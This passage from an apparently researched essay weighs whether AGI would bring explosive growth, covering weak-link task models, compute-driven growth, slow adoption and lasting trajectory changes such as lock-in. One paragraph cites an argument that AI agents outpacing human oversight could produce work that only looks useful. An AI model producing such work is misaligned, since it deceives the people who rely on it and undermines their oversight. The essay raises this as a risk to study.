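These are one-off gains, and they leave out research, which might produce the robots to do the physical work as well.

### How low is σ?

Nobody has measured σ across tasks directly, but economists have estimated how easily firms substitute capital for labour. That should be easier than substituting one task for another, because a firm facing higher wages can also hand more tasks to machines. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat those estimates as an upper bound on σ. One literature review finds an average of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, and two recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7.

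They also look at what businesses pay for computing. Computers' share of income in the American private business sector rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. Meanwhile computing power became far cheaper, with chips holding about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If σ were above 1, their share should have grown as the price of computing fell.

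This is fairly good evidence that σ is below 1, but the range from 0.3 to 0.7 is wide. If half the economy became free, output would rise by 35 percent with σ at 0.3 and fivefold with σ at 0.7. All of the evidence also comes from machines built for particular jobs. A computer that can only calculate runs out of valuable calculations, but a machine that can learn new jobs can move to wherever labor is scarce.

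Evidence from AI research is inconclusive. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how well researchers' work can substitute for computing power at AI companies. In its basic model, the two are strong substitutes. In another, which accounts for the increasing size of frontier experiments, σ is close to zero, so extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips. The paper's data on computing and wages were too limited to show which model is right.

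Another objection is that economies shift towards whatever is cheap. If people can get most of what they want from the automated part of the economy, the economy can keep growing without the rest. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, show that this is mathematically possible, using an example in which tasks are imperfect substitutes but none is essential, so output can grow indefinitely through any one of them. But they also point out that rising incomes shifted demand towards health care, education and entertainment in the past. The first two still employ a lot of people, so this shift could make weak links more important.

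### How much of past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti use American data to work out how automation has contributed to growth. In their model, a person or a machine can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. They study total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantity of capital and labour doesn't explain.

Replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing to productivity on the day it happens, because a firm switches at the point where the two cost the same. The benefit comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. For the private business sector since 1950, the calculation is:

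TFP growth = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 ≈ 1.2 percent a year

The −0.1 combines improvements in people's productivity with all other sources of growth. Machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and capital's share of income is 0.35.

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if firms had kept buying better machines but never used them for new tasks. The table shows how much TFP growth each sector would have lost. The last two columns are minimum estimates.

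| Sector | No new automation after | Actual TFP growth per year | Machines outpaced people by | Growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 1.2% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 3.3% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers | 1987 | 12.8% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 1.7% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail | 1987 | 1.7% | 8.5 points | 50% |
| Software | 1987 | 1.8% | 3.8 points | 50% |

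The 87 percent is higher than the other figures partly because it covers a longer period. The figure supports the weak-links idea, since better machines did little for growth unless firms could use them for more tasks.

To measure automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades. By these estimates, the automated share of private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, with machines taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. They call this measurement "heroic". If the true pace was half as fast, the minimum estimate of the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The results also depend on σ. Setting it to 0.1 reduces the lost growth from 87 percent to 57 percent.

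The paper is still a draft, and summaries of it disagree because its numbers have changed. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, reports from a February talk that automation accounted for "around half" of past growth. The figures here come from the 29 March draft.

### How fast does growth rise in the simulations?

In the second half of the paper, Jones and Tonetti simulate a future in which automation produces more ideas, and ideas improve machines, which leads to more automation. They keep σ at 0.3 and assume people get 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year. For research, they use the one-third ratio that Bloom and colleagues estimated.

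They run the simulation at two speeds. In the slow version, machines improve faster than people by 3.6 percentage points a year, as they have in private business as a whole. In the fast version, the gap is 9.5 points, as in the computer sector. At each speed, they vary the amount of work that machines never take over.

| | Machines improve as in all private business | Machines improve as in the computer sector |
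|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start (2020) | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person against the 2% trend | 13% higher in 2060 | About 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Explosive growth, but not for at least 75 years | Infinite income before 2060 |
| If human tasks shrink towards zero but never vanish | Growth very slowly approaches 19% | Infinite income before 2060 |
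| If people always do 3% of tasks | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% |

Even in the fast version, growth doesn't pass 20 percent a year until after 2040. Newer slides for Charles Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, raise that version's starting rate to 4.7 percent, followed by 7.3 and then 13 percent. The dates can't be taken literally, because the simulation begins in 2020 and would put growth above 5 percent a year by now.

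Jones also wrote an essay with the same title for the Journal of Economic Perspectives. In its abstract, he considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but argues that this requires automating the vast majority of weak links first. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, a period that included electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts an illustration from the essay in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, here counted as half of the economy's inputs, and total output rises by 19 percent. The formula gives the same result if σ is 0.2.

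### Does the calibration assume AGI away?

The slow simulation extends the past 70 years of automation. If machines keep taking over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, people will still do about 8 percent of all tasks in 2075, or somewhat less because automation speeds up in the simulation. With HLMI, machines could do all of them. The 2.5 percent growth rate therefore applies to a world without HLMI, and using it to lower P(TAI | AGI) would count the difficulty of automation twice.

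Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes much the same complaint. It forecasts robots with general human-level skills around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. On this view, σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, and the speed of automation matters instead. It adds that the historical data barely reflect AI that can transfer what it learns from one task to another.

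In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects to the model's structure. In the model, new ideas improve productivity across all tasks, whereas real companies would have an enormous incentive to work on the bottlenecks. The model also leaves out digital workers that can multiply faster than people, and any separate process by which AI improves AI. Coey admits that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

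The point about incentives has some theoretical support. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Farboodi, Koh and Xia, models an economy in which machines improve at a task by gathering data from it. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, a weak link's scarcity makes it valuable to remove, so investment flows towards the tasks where data are scarce and automation keeps spreading.

Jones and Tonetti's own equations show how much faster automation would have to be. As long as capital's share of income stays steady and other sources of growth have faded, growth in income per person is roughly:

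0.5 percent + 1.43 × (share of remaining human tasks automated each year)

The 1.43 is 1/(1 − σ) with σ at 0.3. To reach 20 percent growth, machines would have to take over about 13 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, seven or eight times the historical pace. After twenty years, people would be doing between 1 and 2 percent of tasks instead of 19 percent. Growth could therefore be explosive even with a low σ, but only if automation runs about three times as fast as it did in the computer sector, where machines took over 4.2 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

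That would be unprecedented, but so would AGI. An increase of 13 percent a year even looks modest for what HLMI could do, though building and deploying enough machines could take much longer. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes a similar condition in the model by Davidson and colleagues.

The simulation's long-run result is also close to a threshold. By Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, growth eventually explodes if machines take over more than about 1.75 percent of the remaining tasks each year at the start, and their estimate for private business is 1.7 percent. An error in the ChatGPT measurements far too small to notice could mean that growth explodes rather than very slowly approaching 19 percent, although either outcome would take many decades to become visible.

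### What limits growth once machines can do all essential work?

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) starts where Jones and Tonetti's simulations end. He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, or compute, and assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit. His definition of compute includes the energy and machinery needed for physical work, so robots count too.

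Restrepo calls a type of work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless the amount of that work also grows or its value rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, science and national security. Other work is supplementary, meaning that output can keep growing without either. Supplementary work includes arts and crafts, hospitality and perhaps the work of academic economists.

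He shows that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. If people alone did some of it, that part would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and its value would rise until using compute for it became worthwhile. Some supplementary work may remain with people forever, but this doesn't hold growth down. If we leave that work aside, output becomes:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the supply of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace everyone's work, and A converts compute into output. People's work now adds to what machines produce instead of limiting it. As Q grows, H matters less, and output grows at the same rate as compute.

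If machines also do the science, growth is faster:

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, which matches the one-third ratio, compute growth of 15 percent a year produces output growth of 20 percent a year. A couple of decades of growth at that rate would meet the forum post's threshold.

Restrepo stresses that his model has no singularity, but that is because he assumes compute grows at a fixed rate however rich the economy becomes. If a richer economy built chips faster, growth could accelerate, as it does in Erdil and Besiroglu's models. His result is therefore weak evidence on whether explosive growth is possible.

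Slow growth in compute could also hold economic growth down. Thompson and colleagues note that annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent between 1994 and 2003 to 4 percent between 2015 and 2018. The parallel chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but are subject to the same physical limits. Better software has compensated so far. Between 2014 and 2023, it improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have, while more efficient hardware provided a 45-fold gain. If both kinds of progress ran out, more compute would cost proportionally more. Growth could then come only from building more chips and power plants, which might still be fast if machines did the building.

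### Could physical work, land or energy take over as the weak link?

Tasks that people find easy, such as walking or handling objects, are often hard for machines. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds this to Restrepo's model by making physical work far more expensive to automate than cognitive work, and some of it impossible. If physical work earns a share *b* of income and people have to do it, then:

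growth of output = (1 − *b*) × growth of compute + *b* × growth of human physical work

The last term includes improvements in workers' productivity. If *b* is one half, compute grows at 22 percent a year, and human physical work stays constant, the economy grows by roughly 11 percent a year. This is well below the 20 percent threshold but still extraordinary.

Even so, the equation overstates the growth prospects, because it assumes that σ between cognitive and physical work is exactly 1. At 0.3 or 0.5, growth would gradually fall towards the rate at which physical work expands. Bara also gives an example in which machines can take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after 92. Those dates mean little, because the example treats an estimate of the world's computing capacity per second as its capacity per year and assumes a workforce of only half a million people.

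HLMI includes physical work, so in that case only inputs nobody can manufacture could still hold growth down. Thompson and colleagues mention materials, space and energy. If natural resources keep their 5 percent share of income and everything else becomes free, the formula for free tasks puts a ceiling on output. With σ at 1/2, the ceiling is 20 times today's output, which an economy growing by 20 percent a year would reach in about 16 years. With σ at 0.3, it is only 3.6 times today's output, and the same growth rate would reach it in seven years.

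This argument against explosive growth, even from HLMI, assumes that the supply of usable resources is fixed. Most land and sunlight is still unused. If machines made ten times as much energy, material and usable land available, the ceiling on output would be ten times higher. With σ at 1/2, it would be 200 times today's output, enough for 29 years of growth at 20 percent. Restrepo similarly argues that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Also, the estimates of σ are for capital and labour, and there is no particular reason to expect the same value for land.

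Resource limits are therefore more likely to end a boom than to prevent one. They could still keep growth below 20 percent if mines and power plants take a long time to build.

### When would a weak link prevent explosive growth altogether?

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, tasks that are hard to automate only delay explosive growth, unless people have to do some essential ones forever. If people must always do even 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at their work.

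Their examples of work that people will probably keep for several decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and playing professional sports. By definition, HLMI could do the wiring. Sport may always need people, because spectators care about human struggle. But it is hard to believe that a shortage of athletes would stop the economy from growing, so sport is what Restrepo calls supplementary work.

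Checking machines' work is a more serious candidate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that if the number of AI agents grows faster than human oversight, they would produce work that looks useful but isn't, which would erode the economy's capital. If only people can verify AI's work, the number of people limits how much of it anyone can safely use. Machines could check other machines, but only if people trust the checkers. Verification could therefore remain a weak link even after machines can do every productive task, until it too can be reliably automated.

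A delay reduces the probability of extraordinary growth less than a permanent limit does, because a boom that begins thirty years after HLMI still counts as a transformation caused by AGI. But a long delay leaves time for other things to happen first. Charles Jones argues that weak links may bring the risks forward even as they hold the benefits back, since breaking one link can ruin a chain that improving one link would barely strengthen. An AI that is superhuman only at software would make the economy slightly richer, but someone could use it to attack the financial system or a virology lab. In the three-condition chain, a low σ is therefore a reason to lower the growth estimate for weaker forms of AGI and perhaps to raise the estimate for catastrophe.

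## Could AGI exist and go largely unused?

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which could do every job better and more cheaply than people, would change nothing until people used it. It could exist for years while most offices, hospitals and factories operated much as before.

### Why might use lag behind capability?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for a long lag in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. "Normal" doesn't mean minor here, because they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They expect AI to go through the same stages as those technologies did, and its largest effects to take decades:

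- Invention produces new methods, such as large language models.
- Innovation turns those methods into products, such as an editor that writes code.
- Adoption is the decision by a person or firm to use a product.
- Diffusion, in their narrow sense, is the change in working practices, organisations, laws and norms that lets people get the full benefit.

A better model speeds up invention but does much less for the later stages. When people are slow to use a product, invention slows too, because developers learn what is wrong with the product by watching people use it. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, compares AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, whose development goes back about 20 years. Losing a chess game harms no one, so a chess program can learn from its mistakes much faster than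 a car that has to be tested on real roads.

Many other uses of AI are more like driving than chess. The software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, so a sensible hospital will test the next such tool slowly. Law can also limit how quickly AI is adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no AI system can fully replace a medical researcher unless society lets it run large experiments on people, which they think society shouldn't and won't do.

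Organisations also need somebody to be accountable for the work. In a 2026 interview, Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan divided software engineering into three roughly equal parts: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, including checking it and being accountable for it. AI now writes most of the code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. If writing the code took no time and the other two parts stayed the same, each engineer could produce at most 50 percent more. Narayanan says the other two parts have, if anything, expanded to fill the time saved.

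In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor apply this argument to AGI. They deny that large effects suddenly begin at any particular level of capability. They also distinguish capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which depends on what people allow the system to do. They answer "Maybe" to whether AGI could eventually produce growth of 10 percent a year, and add that laws and institutions already block much simpler kinds of growth, such as building public infrastructure.

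The AGI they imagine is fairly weak. It is a more competent version of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, that can find any web page and run any code but can't learn from experience without retraining. Such a system might satisfy some definitions of AGI and still fail badly at many real jobs. They agree that AI which outperformed people at most economically valuable work would be "unquestionably impactful", but they regard whether a system does so as a fact about the world that laboratory tests can't establish. Their argument is therefore much stronger against a boom from weak AGI than against one from HLMI.

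### How long did electricity take to change factories?

Electric motors date from the 1880s, but factories became much more productive only in the 1920s, according to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*. The summary treats this delay as the paper's central analogy.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. The machines had to stand within reach of the shaft. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

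The large gains came from giving each machine its own electric motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey factories, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. These changes required new buildings, new wiring, and managers who understood the new layout. An owner whose old factory still made money had little reason to tear it down. Electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and about half by 1920.

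The length of the lag depends on when one starts counting. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) cites one estimate of about 30 years for electricity. It also reports that Goldman Sachs assumes a productivity boom starts about 20 years after a breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses have adopted it. Steam took even longer. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, partly because the sectors that used it were at first a small part of the economy (IMF, 2025).

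Economists call the usual pattern the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm's 100 employees make $10 million of goods a year, and the firm has 10 of them spend a year reorganising its work around AI. Output falls to $9 million while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent. The new way of working is a valuable asset, but official statistics mostly leave it out. If the same 100 people later make $12 million of goods a year, productivity is 20 percent above where it started, and its graph looks roughly like a J. *AI anxiety*, an essay from February 2026, lists data systems, compliance and retraining among the things firms must pay for before AI helps them much.

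The J-curve is a reason to be patient with poor early figures, but a technology that will never have much effect can produce the same dip. The economist Paul Krugman thinks electrification is a good comparison but gives equal weight to two other episodes. The information technology boom of the 1990s and 2000s faded disappointingly early, and the great boom after the Second World War didn't come from radical new technologies.

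Electricity's eventual effect was also modest by the standard used here. One estimate in Cunningham's collection assumes that a wave like the European electricity boom of the 1920s would add 1.3 percentage points to annual growth. If AGI spread like electricity and had an effect of the same size, it would never be transformative.

### Which brakes would hold everywhere?

Regulation can slow a technology for a long time. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks have become obvious. An IMF study in Cunningham's collection estimates that regulation could cut Europe's productivity gains from AI by over 30 percent if it halves what AI can do in the regulated tasks and sectors. That estimate covers five years and fairly modest AI,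 so it is weak evidence about AGI, but it suggests that ordinary rules reduce gains without eliminating them.

Most large economies would also have to restrict AGI to prevent a transformation. Suppose countries with a tenth of world output allow AGI and grow by 20 percent a year, while the others restrict it and grow by 2 percent. The permissive countries would match the others' combined output in less than 14 years. In practice they would need chips, minerals and customers from abroad, so their growth would probably be slower. But the other countries would see them catching up every year, and many would relax their own rules long before the permissive countries matched their output. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that a country's economic success depends less on inventing AI than on getting people to use it well, which gives governments a reason to remove obstacles.

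A political ban is harder to get around than ordinary regulation because it can cover a whole technology. Bans tend to last when breaking them brings little advantage, as with human cloning, but they spread less well when the technology is useful. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, while China kept building new ones. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that a ban on spreading AI capabilities would constantly erode. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken inspectors, treaties, decades of diplomacy and even military force, and it has worked partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, they say, and rival states can match the best models within months.

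This is less of a problem for a ban on mass use, because anyone can hide a copy of a model, but a boom would require enormous numbers of data centres, power stations and robot factories, which are hard to hide. If the United States and China both feared AGI more than they feared each other, they might be able to enforce limits on its use for decades. Of all the obstacles to using AGI, such limits are probably the most likely to hold worldwide, though governments would have to keep giving up a great deal of income and military power to maintain them.

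People can also refuse to use AI when no law restricts it. In the talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) argues for refusing it in education. A school system can keep AI out for a long time because few families can easily leave. A manufacturer that refuses to use AI has to persuade customers to pay more. Some will do so for bread or furniture, but few will for steel. Refusal is therefore likely to be patchy unless voters turn it into law.

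People often leave a technology unused simply out of indifference, which is easier to overcome. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. The *Guide* reports that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically.

A preference for human service could last everywhere, because competition doesn't weaken it. If patients want a human nurse, a hospital gains nothing by offering a robot. Such services could limit growth in measured output, but machines could still greatly expand the supply of energy, housing and medicine. *AI anxiety* notes that richer people often choose more leisure, so output grows less than productivity. This matters much less with human-level machine intelligence, because the machines can keep working when people stop.

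These brakes mostly reduce the chance of extraordinary growth. They protect less against catastrophe because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything.

### Could AGI do the work of adoption itself?

Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory around it, AGI might be able to study how a firm works, write the software the firm needs, train the staff and prepare the paperwork for regulators. *Lab vs. Life* raises this possibility, noting that people had to restructure jobs to fit earlier technologies, whereas AI might adapt itself to the job.

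Narayanan doubts that capability alone would be enough for AGI to be widely used. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra, he argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside organisations, and that this limits its speed. Cotra asks whether AI might instead transfer skills from areas where data are easy to collect. If it could, it might learn a new job about as fast as a new employee does, in months instead of decades.

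The answer again depends on how AGI is defined. Middle AGI can finish complex projects lasting months at an expert level, so it must already handle surprises well, and the objection that AI handles them badly doesn't apply to it. The remaining obstacles mainly concern permission, such as whether customers trust the machine, who is liable for its mistakes, and whether the law requires a person to sign.

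*AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can do everything people can, including managing other AIs. This goes too far, because a rule that only a doctor may prescribe a drug would still apply if a machine became better at prescribing. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally in the *Guide* that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

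Another reply is that new firms don't have to wait for old ones to change. Mounk suggested to Narayanan that companies designed around AI from the start might be much better at replacing human judgment. The history of electrification gives this some support, since an owner building a new factory could plan it around separate electric motors without scrapping anything.

Replacing old firms still takes time. Suppose AI-based firms start with 1 percent of an industry's sales, and their sales grow by 50 percent a year relative to those of older firms. They would have half the market after about 11 years, or nearly 21 if the relative growth were 25 percent a year. Such firms can move quickly in software or online retail, but a new hospital or airline needs licences, buildings and a safety record. This reply is therefore a good reason to expect a shorter delay than electricity had, but not to rule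 out a delay.

### What can anyone infer from the economy of 2026?

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and has begun to solve mathematical problems on which the best human mathematicians had failed for years, but the American economy looks much more ordinary. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that annual growth in output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026, near the low end of its range over the past two years. Axios reported that the government's revised estimate put GDP growth in the same quarter at an annual rate of 4.3 percent.

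That growth rate is high for the United States, but it covers a single quarter, in which output rose by a little over 1 percent. The government revised the rate upwards partly because of business investment in AI. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not its computers make anyone more productive, so output per hour is a better test than GDP growth of whether AI is helping people work.

People who hold the normal-technology view can reasonably infer that astonishing capabilities can coexist with ordinary productivity growth, at least for a while. Surveys of use are consistent with this. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a global PwC workforce survey in which only 14 percent of respondents used generative AI daily and 6 percent used AI agents. How to Think About Technology's *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) describes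 people as adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable."

However, Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that people have taken up AI faster than most technologies in history. Both descriptions can be right, because they measure different things. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours, according to figures that *Lab vs. Life* quotes from Narayanan and Kapoor. Someone who expects a boom can also argue that proofs of famous theorems have almost no market value and that many of the strongest capabilities are only months old, but they can't treat the 4.3 percent as the start of the boom.

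The figures should change opinions only slightly. Suppose the chance of productivity growth above 3 percent this year was 30 percent if a theory of fast adoption was right, and 5 percent if a theory of slow adoption was right. Someone who thought the two theories equally likely should, after seeing growth of 2.1 percent, still give the fast theory a probability of about 42 percent. The 30 and 5 percent are invented, but few people who expected a boom expected one by the autumn of 2026. Current systems also can't do everything HLMI could, so the figures are indirect evidence about a world with HLMI.

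GDP also misses some of the benefits. If a person used to pay $200 for a translation and now gets it free from a chatbot, measured spending falls by $200 even if the translation is just as good. Statisticians adjust for falling prices, but when they calculate growth, they weight each product by how much people spend on it. If the price of a service falls by 90 percent and people buy three times as much, spending on it falls by 70 percent, and further improvements add less to measured growth.

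Consumer surplus is the gap between what something is worth to buyers and what they pay for it. Of the 14 growth forecasts that Cunningham compares, 13 don't discuss it. AI could therefore be improving people's lives noticeably more than growth figures indicate, but this could hardly hide a transformation as large as the Industrial Revolution. Changes on that scale would also appear in energy use, construction and life expectancy, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a qualitative change in GDP growth is a good proxy for a fundamental change in the economy.

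### Five years or fifty?

Narayanan and Kapoor leave open the possibility that AI will eventually transform the world. They describe what they consider the median outcome, decline to give probabilities, and say they don't know what will follow the world of advanced AI they describe. Narayanan told Mounk that the transformation might be "on the scale of electricity, the various industrial revolutions." *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, says they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but disagrees with them about how much AI will eventually change human life.

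Much of this dispute is about time. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) identify three questions that divide people who expect AGI to transform society from those who doubt it. One is which time frame is right for predictions, and they argue that technical expertise doesn't settle it.

The two parts of the disagreement are easy to separate. Let *q* be the chance that AGI ever proves transformative, and F(T) the chance that a transformation, if it comes, begins within T years of AGI. Then:

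P(TAI within T years | AGI) = *q* × F(T)

The table sets *q* at 60 percent as an example, assumes that the chance of a transformation beginning is the same every year until it begins, and varies only the median delay.

| Median delay after AGI | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 30% | 45% | 56% | 60% |
| 20 years | 10% | 18% | 30% | 49% |
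| 40 years | 5% | 10% | 18% | 35% |

Two people who agree that the eventual chance is 60 percent could therefore give answers of 5 and 60 percent, if the first assumes a long delay and a five-year limit and the second assumes a short delay and a fifty-year limit. The five-year figures may be too high for the longer delays, because adoption usually starts slowly and then speeds up.

For AGI never to bring a transformation, something lasting, such as a worldwide ban, would have to hold it back, or its full effect would have to be no larger than electricity's. Slow adoption alone only shifts probability to later dates, towards the right of the table. The usual definitions of TAI set no deadline, so someone who doubts that AGI would lead to TAI only because firms and governments are slow to adopt it should lower their five-year estimate of P(TAI | AGI) a lot and their fifty-year estimate much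 less.

But a longer time limit makes the forecast harder to check. Fisher and Severini recall that the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the growth of coal extraction, predicted in the 1900s that technological progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025. Even fifty years can be too short. A fifty-year limit starting from Watt's patent would have ended in 1819, about a decade before steam began to have a visible effect on British productivity.

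## What other change could be as large as the Industrial Revolution?

The third condition in the forum post covers worlds where AGI causes neither a global catastrophe nor extraordinary growth but still changes the course of civilisation.

Suppose somebody builds AGI in 2035, the world economy grows by 3 percent a year for the rest of the century, and no great war or engineered pandemic follows. By 2070, though, a few governments run most of the world with armies and civil services made up almost entirely of machines, and no voter, striking worker or mutinous soldier can remove them. A historian might well call this the largest political change since the first states formed, even though the century's economic growth was fairly ordinary.

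### How can anyone compare such a change with industrialisation?

The term "trajectory change" comes from moral philosophy. Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), argues that what matters most is the general path along which our descendants develop over millions of years or longer. The reference entry *Trajectory change* describes that path as a set of graphs showing people's wealth, happiness, technology, science and culture over time. A trajectory change is a lasting shift in those graphs. Beckstead distinguishes this from speeding up development. If AGI only brought the world of 2100 forward to 2080, the graphs would move to the left but keep their shape.

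MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, give three measures of how much an event matters:

- Significance is the average value that the new state of affairs adds per unit of time.
- Persistence is how long that state of affairs lasts.
- Contingency is the share of that time that would not have happened without the event.

If V is the value of the state of affairs, T is how long it lasts, and Δ marks the difference the event makes, then:

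ΔV = (ΔV/ΔT) × T × (ΔT/T)

In their example, a state of affairs is worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods. It exists in all four periods if the event happens, but only in the second and third if it doesn't. The event therefore adds two periods, worth 1 + 8 = 9 in total. Significance is 4.5, persistence is 4 and contingency is one half, so their product is also 9.

The Industrial Revolution scores very high on significance, with income per person up about 33-fold in two centuries, and it has persisted so far. Its contingency is harder to judge, because another country might have industrialised if Britain hadn't. If industrial society lasts 1,000 years and would otherwise have begun 200 years later, its contingency is only 20 percent.

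Multiplying a change's value per year by how long it lasts can give a misleading measure of its size. A change worth a hundredth as much per year as industrialisation, but lasting a hundred times as long, has the same total value even if nobody notices it. A candidate for the third condition should therefore have to change most people's lives within a few generations and then last for a century or more. Considering contingency helps exclude changes that would have happened without AGI, such as the ageing of rich countries.

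These measures don't specify what counts as value, but they don't require economic growth. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, is unsure whether AI will produce explosive growth but thinks it could radically change how people live even without such growth. Convergence Analysis, a research group, defines transformative AI by irreversible change across society and sets no threshold for economic growth.

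### Could AI make values or institutions permanent?

Regimes end because the people who run them die, change their minds, fall out with one another or lose wars. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI could remove most of these causes. They define lock-in as the point after which an important feature of the long-term future, which could previously have turned out in many ways, has only a much smaller set of outcomes with any real chance.

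An institution that wanted to last would first have to preserve its goals. Later readers can't learn from a written constitution how its drafters would have judged a case they never imagined, but an AI system that had discussed thousands of cases with the founders could help answer that question centuries later. The institution could protect the system's stored data by keeping several copies and using the version that most of them share. If each of three copies has an independent 1 percent chance of containing a particular error, most of them will contain it only about 0.03 percent of the time. With five copies, the figure falls to about 0.001 percent. Storing the copies on several continents would guard against fires and earthquakes.

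The institution would also need to make sure its machines kept pursuing those goals, since learning new things might change the machines. It could start a fresh copy of the original system for every important decision, let many copies vote, and keep retesting the systems that do routine work. Finally, it would have to stop rivals. If it dominated militarily and economically, it could use loyal machines to watch for anyone building a competing power.

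*AGI and Lock-in* calls the arguments about storage and defence solid but is less sure that the machines' goals would stay fixed. It mainly examines whether lock-in is feasible and says little about whether anyone would choose it. It assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, which is close to HLMI.

Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as a weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He had in mind societies that stay stable for billions of years, but two or three centuries would be enough to match the Industrial Revolution. Dynasties and churches have lasted that long without computers, so the doubt is whether one set of rules could hold across the whole world.

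Lock-in doesn't require explosive growth. A regime could even halt technological progress to avoid situations in which its values wouldn't settle what to do, and *AGI and Lock-in* notes that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years in complete stagnation. A worldwide agreement to restrict AGI, one of the likelier obstacles to explosive growth, might itself be a trajectory change. If the United States and China built AI systems to enforce such an agreement permanently, they would both limit growth and lock in much of the world's political order. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* lists other things people might lock in after AGI, including a world government, the legal rights of digital beings and the allocation of resources in space.

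One argument for expecting lock-in is that if the world has a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1 percent a year, the probability is 63 percent within 1,000 years but only 5 percent within 50. This is a decent reason to expect lock-in eventually but a weak one to expect it soon after AGI, and a lock-in 700 years later would be hard to attribute to AGI.

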